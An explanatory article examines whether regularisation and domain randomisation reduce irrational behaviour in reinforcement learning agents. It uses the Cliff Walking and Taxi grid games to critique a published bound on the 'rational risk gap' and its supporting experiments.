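# Regularisation and varied training environments as remedies for irrational behaviour in trained agents

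## What counts as irrational behaviour, and the two remedies

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program, called an agent, by reward. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number as a reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. Engineers train game-playing programs, robots and language models this way. People rarely use an agent in the same setting it was trained in, and agents that did well in training often choose badly in the new setting.

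Regularisation and varied training are two common remedies for irrational behaviour in trained agents. Regularisation constrains the agent during training to keep its network simple or its behaviour close to some reference. Varied training gives the agent many versions of its environment to learn from instead of one. How well either works depends on what counts as irrational, and researchers in AI, economics and philosophy disagree about that.

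### An agent on a cliff edge

Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking*, a widely used practice environment, is a grid of four rows and twelve columns. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and has to reach the bottom-right corner, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. It can move up, down, left or right. It loses one point for each step, or 100 if the step takes it over the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The run, or episode, ends when the agent reaches the goal.

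The cell the agent stands in is its state, the move it makes is its action, and the points are its reward. A policy, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines it, is a mapping from states to actions; it may also give each action a probability. The value function measures how much reward the agent can expect from a state onwards, so a state with a poor immediate reward can still have a high value if good ones usually follow. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the value of a starting state $s_0$ under a policy $\pi$ as

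$$V_\pi(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}R(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0,\pi\right],$$

where $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the expectation averages over chance. On the cliff grid the best attainable value from the start is −13: one step up, eleven to the right along the edge, one down. The action-value $Q(s,a)$ is the same kind of sum when the agent first takes action $a$ and then carries on with its policy. Written $Q^*$, it assumes that the agent carries on in the best possible way.

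The agent isn't told any of this. In one common method, it tries moves, keeps an estimate of $Q$ for each cell and move, and after every step shifts the estimate for the move it just made towards the reward it got plus the highest estimate for any move from the cell it reached. The estimates for a grid this small fit in a table, but when the input is camera images or text, a neural network has to produce them.

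Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents on a version of this grid in which the environment sometimes replaces the chosen move with a random one. They then ran the agents on the original grid, which has no random moves. Suppose the environment replaces one move in ten. A quarter of the random moves go down, so an agent beside the cliff falls on one step in forty, and over ten such steps its chance of falling is about 22 per cent. Walking one row further from the cliff takes two more steps but cuts that chance to under 1 per cent, so a well-trained agent learns the longer route. When deployed on the original grid, it still takes fifteen steps, although thirteen would be enough.

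Qian and colleagues measure this sort of failure by value loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(a,s)=Q^{*,\dagger}(s,a^{\circ})-Q^{*,\dagger}(s,a).$$

Here $a$ is the action the agent took, $a^{\circ}$ is the best one available, and the dagger marks values in the deployment environment. An action is perfectly rational if it maximises true value there, and any action with a lower value is irrational. In the cell above the start, moving right along the edge is worth −12 and moving up is worth −14, so moving up has a value loss of 2. The other steps of the detour have no value loss. The loss is measured one action at a time, but $Q^*$ includes all future reward. The rational risk gap, as Qian and colleagues call it, is the difference between the sum of these losses over a run and the average sum in training.

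Some errors do far more damage than a loss of two points out of fifteen. Gymnasium also has a slippery version of the grid. According to EnvPool's *toy text*, each move there goes in the intended direction or in one of the two directions at right angles to it, with equal probability. At the start, an agent that tries to go up has a one in three chance of sliding right, over the cliff. An agent that pushes left into the wall can slide only up or down, so it cannot fall, and after three tries on average it slides up and out of the corner. Pushing left is therefore the best policy at the start of the slippery grid. Without the slips, the same policy pushes left forever and loses one point per step.

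### Three standards of rationality

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, surveyed how researchers define rationality and found no unified definition. In AI, rationality mostly means acting to achieve the best outcome, or the best expected one. Economists look for consistent preferences and maximised utility, while philosophers look for justified beliefs and actions. Psychologists still disagree about whether the shortcuts in human reasoning are errors. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also distinguish reasoning from behaviour, which they say is usually easier to assess because an observer can see it.

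Value loss is a strict standard for behaviour. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, judge an agent by a milder one, "expected success given what has been perceived". In their example, a man crosses an empty street and is killed by a door that has fallen off an airliner. Crossing was rational because he could not have foreseen the door. This standard rests on expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. Under this theory, an agent assigns a utility $U(o)$ to each outcome and a probability to each outcome given each action, then picks the action with the largest $\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$. Maximising expected reward is an instance of the same principle. If the two standards share a goal, they differ in which probabilities go into the sum,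 since Russell and Norvig's standard uses the agent's own and value loss uses those of the environment the agent is actually in.

In the cliff example, judging an agent by its value loss and judging it by its own beliefs lead to opposite conclusions. One agent has learned that floors slip, so it keeps one row back from the edge, and its first few steps in deployment give it almost no evidence that this floor is different. It acts well by its own beliefs but still loses two points. A second agent has learned the same slip rate but walks along the edge anyway. It is reckless by its own beliefs, but its value loss is zero because the floor is dry.

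Qian and colleagues choose the objective standard for two reasons. Modern training is so large and opaque that working out what an agent "believes" may be intractable, and the agent's actions affect the people around it more directly than its beliefs do. This seems the right standard for judging remedies, since a bad action does the same damage whether or not it was reasonable given the agent's training. However, the standard also counts losses caused by ignorance that no training could have removed, so a value loss of zero is not always achievable.

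Economists often work with a third standard, consistency. Its best-known requirement is transitivity, which means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Completeness, which requires a preference between every pair of options, is more disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports that many philosophers do not think rationality requires it, and that most decision theorists require only that an agent's preferences can be extended to every pair of options without breaking the other rules.

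Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes to test AI systems this way, using theorems of the form "choices satisfy these axioms if and only if some objective explains them". The test uses only the system's own responses and requires no external set of correct answers. Suppose a language model assigns a probability of 60 per cent to rain tomorrow and 60 per cent to no rain. It would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it does not. It would then spend $1.20 and get back $1 whether or not it rains. Andrews uses the largest guaranteed loss that a bettor can impose on the system, per unit staked (ten cents on the dollar here), as a penalty that developers could apply in training. The penalty is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

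Consistency does not constrain the content of the objective. An agent that walks off the cliff at every opportunity is consistent, because its choices fit an objective on which falling is good. Andrews likewise says that a model can satisfy every axiom with a terrible prior and a terrible utility function. *Choice via AI* (2026) considers an agent that first has to interpret the choice problem it receives. Such an agent's choices can be rational in a recognisable sense without being properly grounded in the problem the user posed.

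An action that loses reward is not always a fault. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi point to random exploration, in which an agent in training gives up reward now to find better routes later, and to Herbert Simon's bounded rationality, in which a decision-maker short of time or computing power takes the first option that is good enough. Value loss includes the reward lost in both cases, so it is not simply a measure of stupidity. This matters less in deployment, where exploration has usually stopped.

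### Bad choices and wrong goals

Suppose the agent can see where the goal is, but the goal was always in the bottom-right corner during training. The agent may have learned to go to the goal or to go to that corner, and no test in the training grid can distinguish the two. If the goal is then moved to the top-right corner, an agent that learned to go to the bottom-right corner still avoids the cliff and takes the shortest path there, but then it stays, losing a point each step. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

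Value loss measures the needless detour and the wrong corner on the same scale, but they may need different remedies. The agent that takes the detour has the right goal but an outdated model of the floor. Training it on dry floors too, and giving it some way to tell dry floors from slippery ones, could correct this. The agent that goes to the wrong corner learned from experience that fitted two goals equally well. A penalty that keeps its network simple gives it no reason to prefer the intended goal, and might even favour the corner, because an agent can find the corner without looking. Training would distinguish the two goals if it varied the intended goal's location, but not if it varied only the slip rate.

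Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi make a related distinction between behaviour that is irrational because it is suboptimal whatever the goal, and behaviour that is only perceived as irrational because the observer does not know the goal. By that test, the corner-seeker is not irrational, however much value it loses.

It is hard to distinguish by observation alone between irrational behaviour and competent pursuit of the wrong goal. If any consistent set of choices fits some objective, then the detour does too, since the agent's objective may penalise being near edges. Testing the agent in new layouts helps to settle the matter. If it repeatedly finds its way around new obstacles to the same wrong corner, it is hard to describe as anything but competent.

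### Forms of regularisation

Some regularisers act on the network, making it harder to fit to incidental features of the agent's single training environment.

- The L2 penalty adds $\lambda\sum_i w_i^2$ to the quantity that training minimises, where the $w_i$ are the network's weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Large weights become expensive, and a network with small weights tends to change its output more gradually from one input to the next.
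- Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, so that the output cannot hang on any single unit. In deployment all of them are normally back on.
- Layer normalisation rescales the signals in a layer separately for each input, $\hat h_i=(h_i-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that layer's signals. The network usually then learns a fresh scale and offset for each.
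- Weight normalisation writes a unit's weights as $w=g\,v/\lVert v\rVert$, so that training adjusts their overall size $g$ separately from their direction $v$.

Layer and weight normalisation are regularisers only in a loose sense. Weight normalisation doesn't restrict the weights by itself, since the scale parameter $g$ can take any value. Qian and colleagues still group both with the L2 penalty, as methods that can limit the complexity of the value function the network learns.

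Other regularisers act on the policy. An entropy bonus adds $\alpha H$ to the reward, where $H=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$ and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. $H$ is zero when the agent always makes the same move in a given state. With four possible moves, $H$ peaks at $\log 4$, when the agent is equally likely to make each one. The bonus keeps an agent from settling on one route before it has tried the others.

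A KL penalty subtracts a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's policy and a reference policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and infinite if the agent ever takes an action that the reference never takes. For a language model, the reference is commonly the model before reinforcement learning. In other algorithms, the reference is the policy from the previous update, so the penalty keeps each update small. If the reference picks evenly among four moves, the divergence equals $\log 4-H$, so an entropy bonus is a KL penalty towards random behaviour. An agent that keeps some of this randomness in deployment will occasionally step off a cliff when moving along its edge.

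### Forms of varied training

Varied training can change the agent's experience without directly modifying its network. In domain randomisation, an engineer picks some parameters of the environment, such as friction, mass, textures or error rates, and a range for each. New values $\xi$ are drawn from those ranges for every episode, and training maximises the average $\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[V_\pi^{\xi}(s_0)\big]$. On the cliff grid, $\xi$ could be the slip rate.

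Procedural generation varies the layout. A program builds a new level at random for each episode, with a different cliff or a different place for the goal, for example. The agent then faces a family of related problems, so it cannot rely on memorising one of them.

A third approach hands the choice of environment to an algorithm, which looks for versions that will teach the agent most. One common guide is regret, the gap between the best possible result in an environment and the result the agent gets. An algorithm that keeps serving up high-regret environments pushes the agent towards minimax regret, that is, towards the policy

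$$\arg\min_\pi \max_\xi \big[V_*^{\xi}(s_0)-V_\pi^{\xi}(s_0)\big],$$

where $V_*^{\xi}$ is the best value attainable in environment $\xi$.

None of these methods is guaranteed to reduce value loss to zero, as the cliff example shows. Suppose half the training episodes have a dry floor, half have a floor where the agent slips on one move in ten, and the agent has no memory. The edge route scores two points more than the detour on the dry floor and more than twenty points less on the slippery one. The detour is better on average and has the smaller worst-case regret of the two routes, so the agent still takes it in deployment and loses two points when the floor is dry. *Reinforcement Learning* treats the slip rate as a hidden context, meaning a fixed fact about the episode that the agent cannot observe directly. To do better, the agent has to remember its own steps and infer from them which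 floor it is on, which takes many steps when only one move in ten goes astray.

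## A bound on irrationality after deployment, and its first test

Qian and colleagues add up the value loss of each action over a whole run and prove a limit on how far the total in deployment can differ from the average total in training. They base their case for both remedies on this theorem, because regularisation should shrink one part of the limit and domain randomisation should shrink another. They tested both predictions on two small grid games.

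### From value loss to the rational risk gap

Write $H$ for the horizon, which is the number of steps in an episode, and $T$ for the number of training episodes. The expected rational value risk of a policy $\pi$ is its total value loss over a run in deployment, averaged over chance:

$$\mathcal{R}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_1^{\dagger}+\ell_2^{\dagger}+\dots+\ell_H^{\dagger}\big],$$

where $\ell_h^{\dagger}$ is the value loss at step $h$. The values behind it, now written $Q_h^{*,\dagger}$, carry the subscript because the reward still to be had from a state depends on how many steps are left. The empirical rational value risk uses the training values $Q_h^{*}$ instead, and averages over the states that the agent met in its $T$ training episodes:

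$$\hat{\mathcal{R}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\ell_1^{t}+\ell_2^{t}+\dots+\ell_H^{t}\big),$$

where $\ell_h^{t}$ is the policy's value loss in the state met at step $h$ of episode $t$.

The rational risk gap is the distance between the two, $|\mathcal{R}(\pi)-\hat{\mathcal{R}}(\pi)|$.

The main version of the definition averages over the states that the trained policy reaches in deployment. Each loss is a drop in the best total the agent can still achieve, so the losses along the way add up to the best attainable score minus the agent's own. The agent that takes the detour on the cliff grid has a risk of 2, since it scores −15 where −13 was possible. Qian and colleagues also consider a special case that averages over the states an optimal policy would reach, including states the trained agent may never visit.

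### The gap is not the level

A small gap means that losses in training are a good guide to losses in deployment, but the losses can be any size. An agent that loses 50 points a run in both settings has a gap of zero. Because the gap is an absolute value, it is 40 both for an agent whose loss falls from 50 points in training to 10 in deployment and for one whose loss rises from 10 to 50. Predicting how an agent will behave therefore requires the training risk as well as the gap.

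In the cliff experiments of Qian and colleagues, one run of the special case with 25 per cent random actions had one of its smallest gaps at the very start, when the agent was least competent. The agent kept falling off the cliff, which ended episodes early and left few steps on which to lose value. The gap then grew as the agent learned to stay on the grid without finding the goal, and shrank only when the agent began to reach the goal.

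*In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, a follow-up on language models by Qian and He, measures the level of risk instead of the gap. Qian and He note that the earlier results for reinforcement learning agents do not apply directly to reasoning by language models. For most models, they drew 64 answers to each question, treated the best as the rational answer, and subtracted the average score from the best score. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, had a risk of 0.479 on a set of mathematics problems called MATH. It got 47 per cent right on average, but at least one of its answers was right for 95 per cent of the problems. On the harder MathArena problems, it got only 0.3 per cent right on average, yet its risk fell to 0.114 because even the best of its 64 answers was right on only 12 per cent of the problems. The level of risk can also make a weak agent look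 better than it is if the agent is compared with its own best attempt. The risk for reinforcement learning agents avoids this by comparing each action with the best one available, whether or not the agent would find it.

### The bound

Qian and colleagues split the gap into an extrinsic part and an intrinsic part. The extrinsic part is the difference between what actions are truly worth in deployment and what they are truly worth in training, and it would remain after unlimited training. The intrinsic part is the difference between true averages in the training environment and averages over the episodes the agent happened to see. It would remain even if deployment were identical to training. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

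$$\begin{aligned}|\mathcal{R}-\hat{\mathcal{R}}|\;\le\;&\underbrace{2L_sH\,W_1(p_0^{\dagger},p_0)+2H^2L_s(L_p+1)\,W_1(p^{\dagger},p)}_{\text{extrinsic}}\\&+\underbrace{4\sum_{h}\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_h(\mathcal{Q}_{\Pi})+2L_{\Pi}H\sqrt{2\log|\mathcal{A}|}+6H^2\sqrt{\log(4H/\delta)/2T}}_{\text{intrinsic}}.\end{aligned}$$

The symbols stand for the following.

- $p_0$ gives the probability of each starting state in training. The transition kernel $p$ gives the probability of each next state after an action. Daggers mark the deployment versions.
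- $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions. If each distribution is a heap of sand, $W_1$ is the least average distance that the sand has to travel to turn one heap into the other. For the kernels, it is the distance at whichever state and action make it largest.
- The three $L$s are Lipschitz constants, which cap how fast one thing can change when another does. If two states are a distance $d$ apart, their values differ by at most $L_s d$. $L_p$ caps how much a change in the kernel adds, at each step, to the drift in where the agent ends up. $L_{\Pi}$ caps how much expected value moves when the policy changes.
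- $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails.
- $\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_h(\mathcal{Q}_{\Pi})$ is the empirical Rademacher complexity, a measure of how flexible a set of functions is. Give every visited state a random sign, plus or minus, and look for the function in the set whose values best match the signs. If even the best match is usually poor, the complexity is low.

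The extrinsic part grows with $H^2$ because errors accumulate in two ways. By step $h$, a difference between the kernels has had $h-1$ chances to lead the agent into different states. After step $h$, rewards in the two environments can differ on each of the $H-h$ remaining steps. Adding both up over an episode gives $H(H-1)/2$, which Qian and colleagues round up to $H^2$, so their published term is about twice as large as their proof requires.

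They describe their assumptions as reasonably mild, but the assumption about $L_s$ has to hold for every policy, and the standard cliff grid, where a fall sends the agent back to the start, fits it badly. One possible policy walks off the cliff whenever it is at the start and pushes left into the wall when it is in the cell above. Rescaling the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, as the theorem requires, makes a fall worth 0 and an ordinary step 0.99. Over 200 steps, the start is then worth 0 under this policy and the cell above it 198, so $L_s$ must be at least 198. With 10 per cent random actions in training, 7.5 per cent of moves from an open cell end two steps away from the intended cell, so $W_1(p^{\dagger},p)$ is at least 0.15. When multiplied out, the extrinsic part of the bound exceeds two million.

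A further result shows that if each reward changes by at most $\varphi$ between training and deployment, the bound grows by $H(H+1)\varphi$, where $H$ is the number of steps. This increase is tolerable for small errors in the reward, but not when the goal moves to a different corner. The rewards at the old and new corners may then change by the full range, which makes $\varphi=1$ and, with 200 steps, adds 40,200 to the bound.

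Qian and colleagues also offer a practical substitute for when the true values, $Q^*$, are unknown. It uses the agent's own estimates instead and adds $2H\epsilon$ to the bound, where $\epsilon$ is the largest error in those estimates. An agent that always takes the action it rates highest has a substitute risk of zero, however wrong its ratings are. All the useful information is then in $\epsilon$, which is as hard to determine as the true values.

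### How large the bound is

The last term, the sampling term, contains no unknown constants, so we can calculate it. A common step limit for Taxi, the second of the two games, is $H=200$, and the experiments used $T=5{,}000$ episodes. With these values and $\delta=0.05$, the ratio $4H/\delta$ is 16,000, and its natural logarithm is 9.68. Dividing by $2T=10{,}000$ and taking the square root gives 0.0311, and multiplying by $6H^2=240{,}000$ gives about 7,500.

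When rewards lie between 0 and 1, an action at step $h$ can lose at most the $H-h+1$ points still available. With $H=200$, the largest possible risk is therefore $200+199+\dots+1=20{,}100$. The sampling term alone is 37 per cent of that maximum.

Even this comparison is generous, because 20,100 is the ceiling for the special case and for the training risk, which applies the finished policy to states that earlier policies reached. In the main version, the deployment risk is the agent's shortfall from the best attainable score, which cannot exceed 200. For an agent with no measured loss in training, the theorem therefore allows a loss of up to 7,500 points per run in deployment, although the agent can lose at most 200. Reducing the sampling term to 200 would take about seven million episodes.

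The sampling term also relies on the training episodes being independent, but in reinforcement learning the agent's behaviour in one episode depends on what it learned from earlier ones. Qian and colleagues state that they assume independence, following previous work.

More training shrinks only the sampling term. As $T$ goes to infinity, the extrinsic part, the complexity term and the term $2L_{\Pi}H\sqrt{2\log|\mathcal{A}|}$ all remain. This doesn't make the theorem false. Many bounds in learning theory are far too large to use as forecasts, and researchers use them to see which quantities the bound depends on. The case for the two remedies relies on using the bound this way, and assumes that a remedy that shrinks a term in the bound also shrinks the gap. It may not, because an upper bound can fall while the quantity it bounds rises. It is also unclear whether either remedy shrinks its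 term.

### Domain randomisation and the Wasserstein distance

Qian and colleagues connect domain randomisation to the extrinsic part. They reason that it makes an agent more robust to shifts between environments and so more rational. In the bound, a change to the simulator can only act through $W_1$, so randomising the simulator lowers the bound only if it brings the simulator closer to the real world.

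Suppose a robot slides across a floor, and its next position shifts by one unit of distance for each unit of friction. The true friction is 0.8, but the engineers don't know this and build a simulator with friction fixed at 0.5. The simulator's prediction of the robot's next position is therefore off by 0.3 units.

Now let the engineers randomise friction evenly over the range from 0.2 to 0.8. All the simulated values lie at or below the true one, so the average distance to it is $0.8-0.5=0.3$, exactly as before. Widening the range to run from 0.1 to 0.9 makes matters slightly worse, at 0.3125. In general, if $X$ is the simulated friction and $x^{\dagger}$ the true one,

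$$W_1=\mathbb{E}\,|X-x^{\dagger}|\;\ge\;|\mathbb{E}X-x^{\dagger}|,$$

and the right-hand side is the distance of a simulator fixed at the average. Randomising around the simulator's own value can therefore never lower the distance. A range from 0.4 to 1.0 does better, at about 0.17, but only because its midpoint is closer to the truth. A simulator fixed at that midpoint, 0.7, would be at 0.1.

The exception is when the real environment is random. If friction on the real floor varies from step to step between 0.2 and 0.8, a simulator fixed at 0.5 is at distance 0.15 from the real floor, and one randomised over the same range is at distance zero. But engineers mostly use domain randomisation for quantities that are fixed but unknown, such as the mass of a particular robot arm.

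The theorem does not by itself explain why domain randomisation helps, because it has a single training kernel and can represent a randomised simulator only as a blurred version of one environment. It cannot represent an agent that meets many distinct floors and learns either to cope with all of them or to work out which one it is on. Other theorems model a range of environments explicitly.

### Regularisation and the complexity term

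Regularisation is supposed to act on the complexity term, which involves the class $\mathcal{Q}_{\Pi}$. This class contains a function $s\mapsto Q_h^{*}(s,a_h^{\pi})$ for each policy $\pi$ the agent could have. The function gives the true value of the action that $\pi$ would pick, not the network's estimate of that value. A penalty on the network can therefore shrink the class only by making some policies impossible.

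An L2 penalty rules out almost no policies for an agent that takes its top-rated action. Halving every action's estimated value does not change the order of the actions, so the agent makes the same choices. In a network with ordinary ReLU units, one can scale down the weights layer by layer until the penalty is tiny, without changing the chosen action in any state. The penalty may still help by changing which policy training finds, and many practitioners would expect it to, but the complexity term does not measure this effect. None of the reported experiments measured the complexity of the trained agents.

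On the cliff grid, regularisation could also lower the bound only to a limited extent. The grid has 48 cells, so the agent visits the same cells repeatedly over 5,000 episodes, and the random signs largely cancel. Even for an agent that can follow any policy, the complexity term with $H=200$ is at most about 3,900. This is roughly half the sampling term, which regularisation does not affect.

Qian and colleagues also assume that the policy is regularised so that each update changes it only slightly, with a KL divergence of at most $\alpha$ between successive policies. They need this because the training states came from thousands of different policies, starting with a random one, whereas the finished policy visits states of its own. They measure the distance between two policies by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. From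 the KL assumption they derive that the finished policy is on average within $\sqrt{2\log|\mathcal{A}|}$ of the policies that generated the data.

The quantity $\sqrt{2\log|\mathcal{A}|}$ is 1.18 with two actions, 1.67 with four and 1.89 with six. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so replacing this quantity with 1 gives a tighter bound and makes the KL assumption unnecessary. The theorem therefore offers no support for KL penalties, even though it assumes one.

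The agents in the experiments would not have met the assumption anyway. The proof sets $\alpha=4\log|\mathcal{A}|/T^2$, which is about $2\times10^{-7}$ for four actions and 5,000 episodes. The agents pick their top-rated move except when they explore at random, at a rate that falls to 5 per cent. If the top two moves in a state swap ranks, the KL divergence there is about 4.

### The experiment

Qian and colleagues trained deep Q-networks (DQNs) on Cliff Walking and Taxi. A DQN learns action-values by the method described earlier for the cliff grid, but with a neural network in place of the table. In Taxi, an agent on a five-by-five grid has to collect a passenger from one landmark and drop them at another. According to the documentation of DI-engine, a reinforcement learning library, a correct drop-off earns 20 points, and an episode ends with the delivery or at a step limit. The 20-point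 reward and Cliff Walking's 100-point penalty for a fall lie outside the range from 0 to 1 that the theorem assumes, so its terms would need scaling up before they could be compared with the measured gaps.

For the tests of regularisation and domain randomisation, the training environment replaced 10 per cent of the agent's moves with random ones, while the deployment environment replaced none. Each set-up had five runs with different random seeds. Both games, Taxi (500 states) and Cliff Walking (48 states), are small enough for a computer to calculate the true action-values exactly, working backwards from the last step. The gaps are therefore measured directly rather than estimated from a learned value function, a strength of the design that is not possible in larger environments.

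Qian and colleagues tested three hypotheses: that regularisers reduce the gap, that domain randomisation reduces it, and that larger shifts between training and deployment increase it. They report that their results fully agree with all three. They give the most complete numbers for the L2 penalty, at five strengths.

| L2 strength | Taxi: gap | Taxi: reward | Cliff Walking: gap | Cliff Walking: reward |
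|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.34 ± 22.91 | −42.84 ± 7.83 | 206.67 ± 26.50 | −96.34 ± 27.72 |
| 10⁻³ | 15.07 ± 5.71 | −16.16 ± 7.53 | 150.13 ± 18.08 | −43.24 ± 15.60 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 17.24 ± 5.66 | −18.08 ± 6.85 | 204.48 ± 24.52 | −41.86 ± 9.41 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 26.95 ± 25.04 | −13.54 ± 4.04 | 167.81 ± 12.83 | −41.74 ± 10.03 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 19.31 ± 6.79 | −15.02 ± 4.80 | 206.66 ± 46.32 | −41.84 ± 24.97 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 16.16 ± 5.55 | −22.18 ± 4.54 | 162.72 ± 16.84 | −41.18 ± 13.08 |

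All ten regularised gaps are smaller than the corresponding unregularised one, as the first hypothesis predicts, although the margin in Cliff Walking at a penalty of 10⁻⁶ is only 0.01. The evidence for a real effect is stronger in Cliff Walking than in Taxi. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the five runs, a Welch t-test between no penalty and a penalty of 10⁻³ gives a p-value of about 0.006 for Cliff Walking. Correcting for the five penalty strengths tried raises that to 0.03. The same t-test gives about 0.12 for Taxi, because the unregularised runs varied so much.

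The results across penalty strengths are harder to reconcile with the theory. If the penalty works by reducing complexity, a stronger penalty should shrink the gap more. In Taxi the gap falls from 35.34 to 15.07 at a strength of 10⁻³, but it falls almost as far, to 16.16, at 10⁻⁷, a penalty ten thousand times weaker. If the squared weights of a network summed to 1,000, a penalty of 10⁻⁷ would add only 0.0001 to the quantity that training minimises. In Cliff Walking the gap falls, rises, falls, rises and falls again as the penalty weakens. Qian and colleagues conclude that 10⁻³ is the most suitable strength in both games, but it was also the largest they tried, so a stronger penalty might have done better or worse.

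Rewards improved much more consistently than gaps. In Cliff Walking, every strength of the L2 penalty raised the average reward from −96 to between −41 and −43, while the gaps ranged from 150 to 207. At 10⁻⁶, the gap was within a hundredth of a point of the unregularised agents' gap. In Taxi, the strength with the best reward, 10⁻⁵, had the largest gap of the five. Reward is probably more useful than the gap for choosing an agent to deploy, and it gives stronger support for the L2 penalty.

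Qian and colleagues report correlations between gap and reward of −0.32 to −0.56, so one accounts for between 10 and 31 per cent of the variation in the other. They call this negative correlation strong, but most statisticians would call it moderate.

The results for layer normalisation and weight normalisation are presented as curves, not in tables. Layer normalisation reduced the gap more than weight normalisation in Taxi, but less in Cliff Walking. In the special case with 25 per cent random actions, the L2 penalty reduced the gap in both games, and the two normalisers showed similar trends. Other researchers have tried the same regularisers on much larger games.

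### What the experimenters randomised

Qian and colleagues report a smaller gap with domain randomisation than with the baseline in both games, especially in Cliff Walking. They are less clear about what they randomised. The appendix describes only one way of altering these environments: changing the share of moves that the environment replaces with random ones. The instructions for their code give a Cliff Walking run as the example of domain randomisation, with a setting called `eps_train` at 0.3, which is apparently the same share, fixed at 30 per cent.

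If so, the experiments varied the share of random moves for two conflicting purposes. Raising the share counts as domain randomisation under the second hypothesis, which predicts a smaller gap, and as environment shift under the third, which predicts a larger one. Drawing the share at random from a range would not remove the conflict, because the distance between the training and deployment kernels is proportional to the share, so a random share gives the same distance as a fixed one with the same average. This kind of domain randomisation brings training closer to deployment only if the average share drops below the baseline's 10 per cent.

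Qian and colleagues are inconsistent about how domain randomisation works. They derive the second hypothesis from the extrinsic bound, but in their conclusions they credit domain randomisation with reducing intrinsic irrationality. In a summary for lay readers, they say that both theory and experiments support "diversifying training environments". The theory does not support it, for the reasons given in the friction example, and the experiments support it only to the extent that random moves count as diversity.

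To test the third hypothesis, agents were trained with 0, 10, 30, 50 and 70 per cent random moves, and the gap was measured on the original grids. The gap rose with the share of random moves in both games. This fits the extrinsic bound, but some of the increase may come from poorer learning, because an agent that loses control of most of its moves reaches the goal less often in training and has fewer successes to learn from. The experiment also covered only the shift from a noisy environment to a reliable one, whereas engineers usually worry that the world will contain hazards that the simulator did not.

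In the special case, which averages over the states an optimal policy would reach, Qian and colleagues write that the gap "has a negative correlation with the environment shifts" and call this consistent with their main results. That would mean the gap shrinks as the shift grows, the reverse of the third hypothesis. The wording may be a writing error. If it isn't, the effect of environment shift on the gap depends on which states are averaged, and the claim of full agreement is wrong for the hypothesis most clearly linked to the theorem.

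## Other proofs about constrained policies and varied training

The bound on the rational risk gap doesn't support KL penalties, and it treats a randomised simulator as a single averaged environment. Other theorems make a better case for both remedies. Some show that penalising the policy protects against changes in the rewards. Others bound how much an agent trained on many environments can lose in the real one. Most of these theorems concern the loss itself rather than the gap between training and deployment.

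### An entropy bonus as insurance

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions worth 1 and 0.9. Without regularisation, it always takes the first. With an entropy bonus of size $\alpha=0.1$ (often called the temperature), the best policy is the softmax,

$$\pi(a)=\frac{e^{r(a)/\alpha}}{\sum_b e^{r(b)/\alpha}},$$

which picks the better action 73 per cent of the time and loses 0.027 on average.

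Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that maximising reward plus an entropy bonus is the same as planning against an adversary who sees the policy and then changes the rewards within a budget. In the two-action case, with a budget that the original rewards only just meet, the adversary may replace $r$ with any $\tilde r$ for which

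$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_a \exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-\tilde r(a)}{\alpha}\right)\le 1.$$

The adversary can cut one reward only by raising another, and larger cuts require disproportionately larger rises. Against the softmax policy, the worst available change makes both actions worth 0.962. Against an agent that always takes the first action, the adversary can cut that action's value almost to 0.931 by making the other action enormously valuable, because the agent never takes it. For any policy, the worst case is the expected original reward minus $\alpha$ times the KL divergence from a uniformly random policy. A larger budget lowers the worst case equally for every policy, so the best policy stays the same.

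Now suppose the two values swap in deployment. The softmax policy loses 0.073 and the fixed choice loses 0.1. If the chance of a swap is $q$, the average losses are $0.027(1-q)+0.073q$ and $0.1q$, which are equal at $q=0.5$. The softmax policy therefore has the lower average loss only if a swap is more likely than not, and in that case always taking the second action would do even better. For a single choice, randomness never gives a lower average loss than the better fixed action. It only reduces the worst loss, and an even split would reduce that further, to 0.05.

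*Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) works out which changes in reward correspond to which penalties. For a KL penalty, the worst case lowers the reward of each action by $\alpha\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. At $\alpha=0.1$, the reward falls by 0.069 for an action the agent takes twice as often as the reference, and can fall by any amount for an action the reference never takes. The penalty therefore protects against rewards that are too high exactly where the agent departs from the reference. Real reward errors need not follow that pattern, and the penalty has known limits when the reward is badly flawed.

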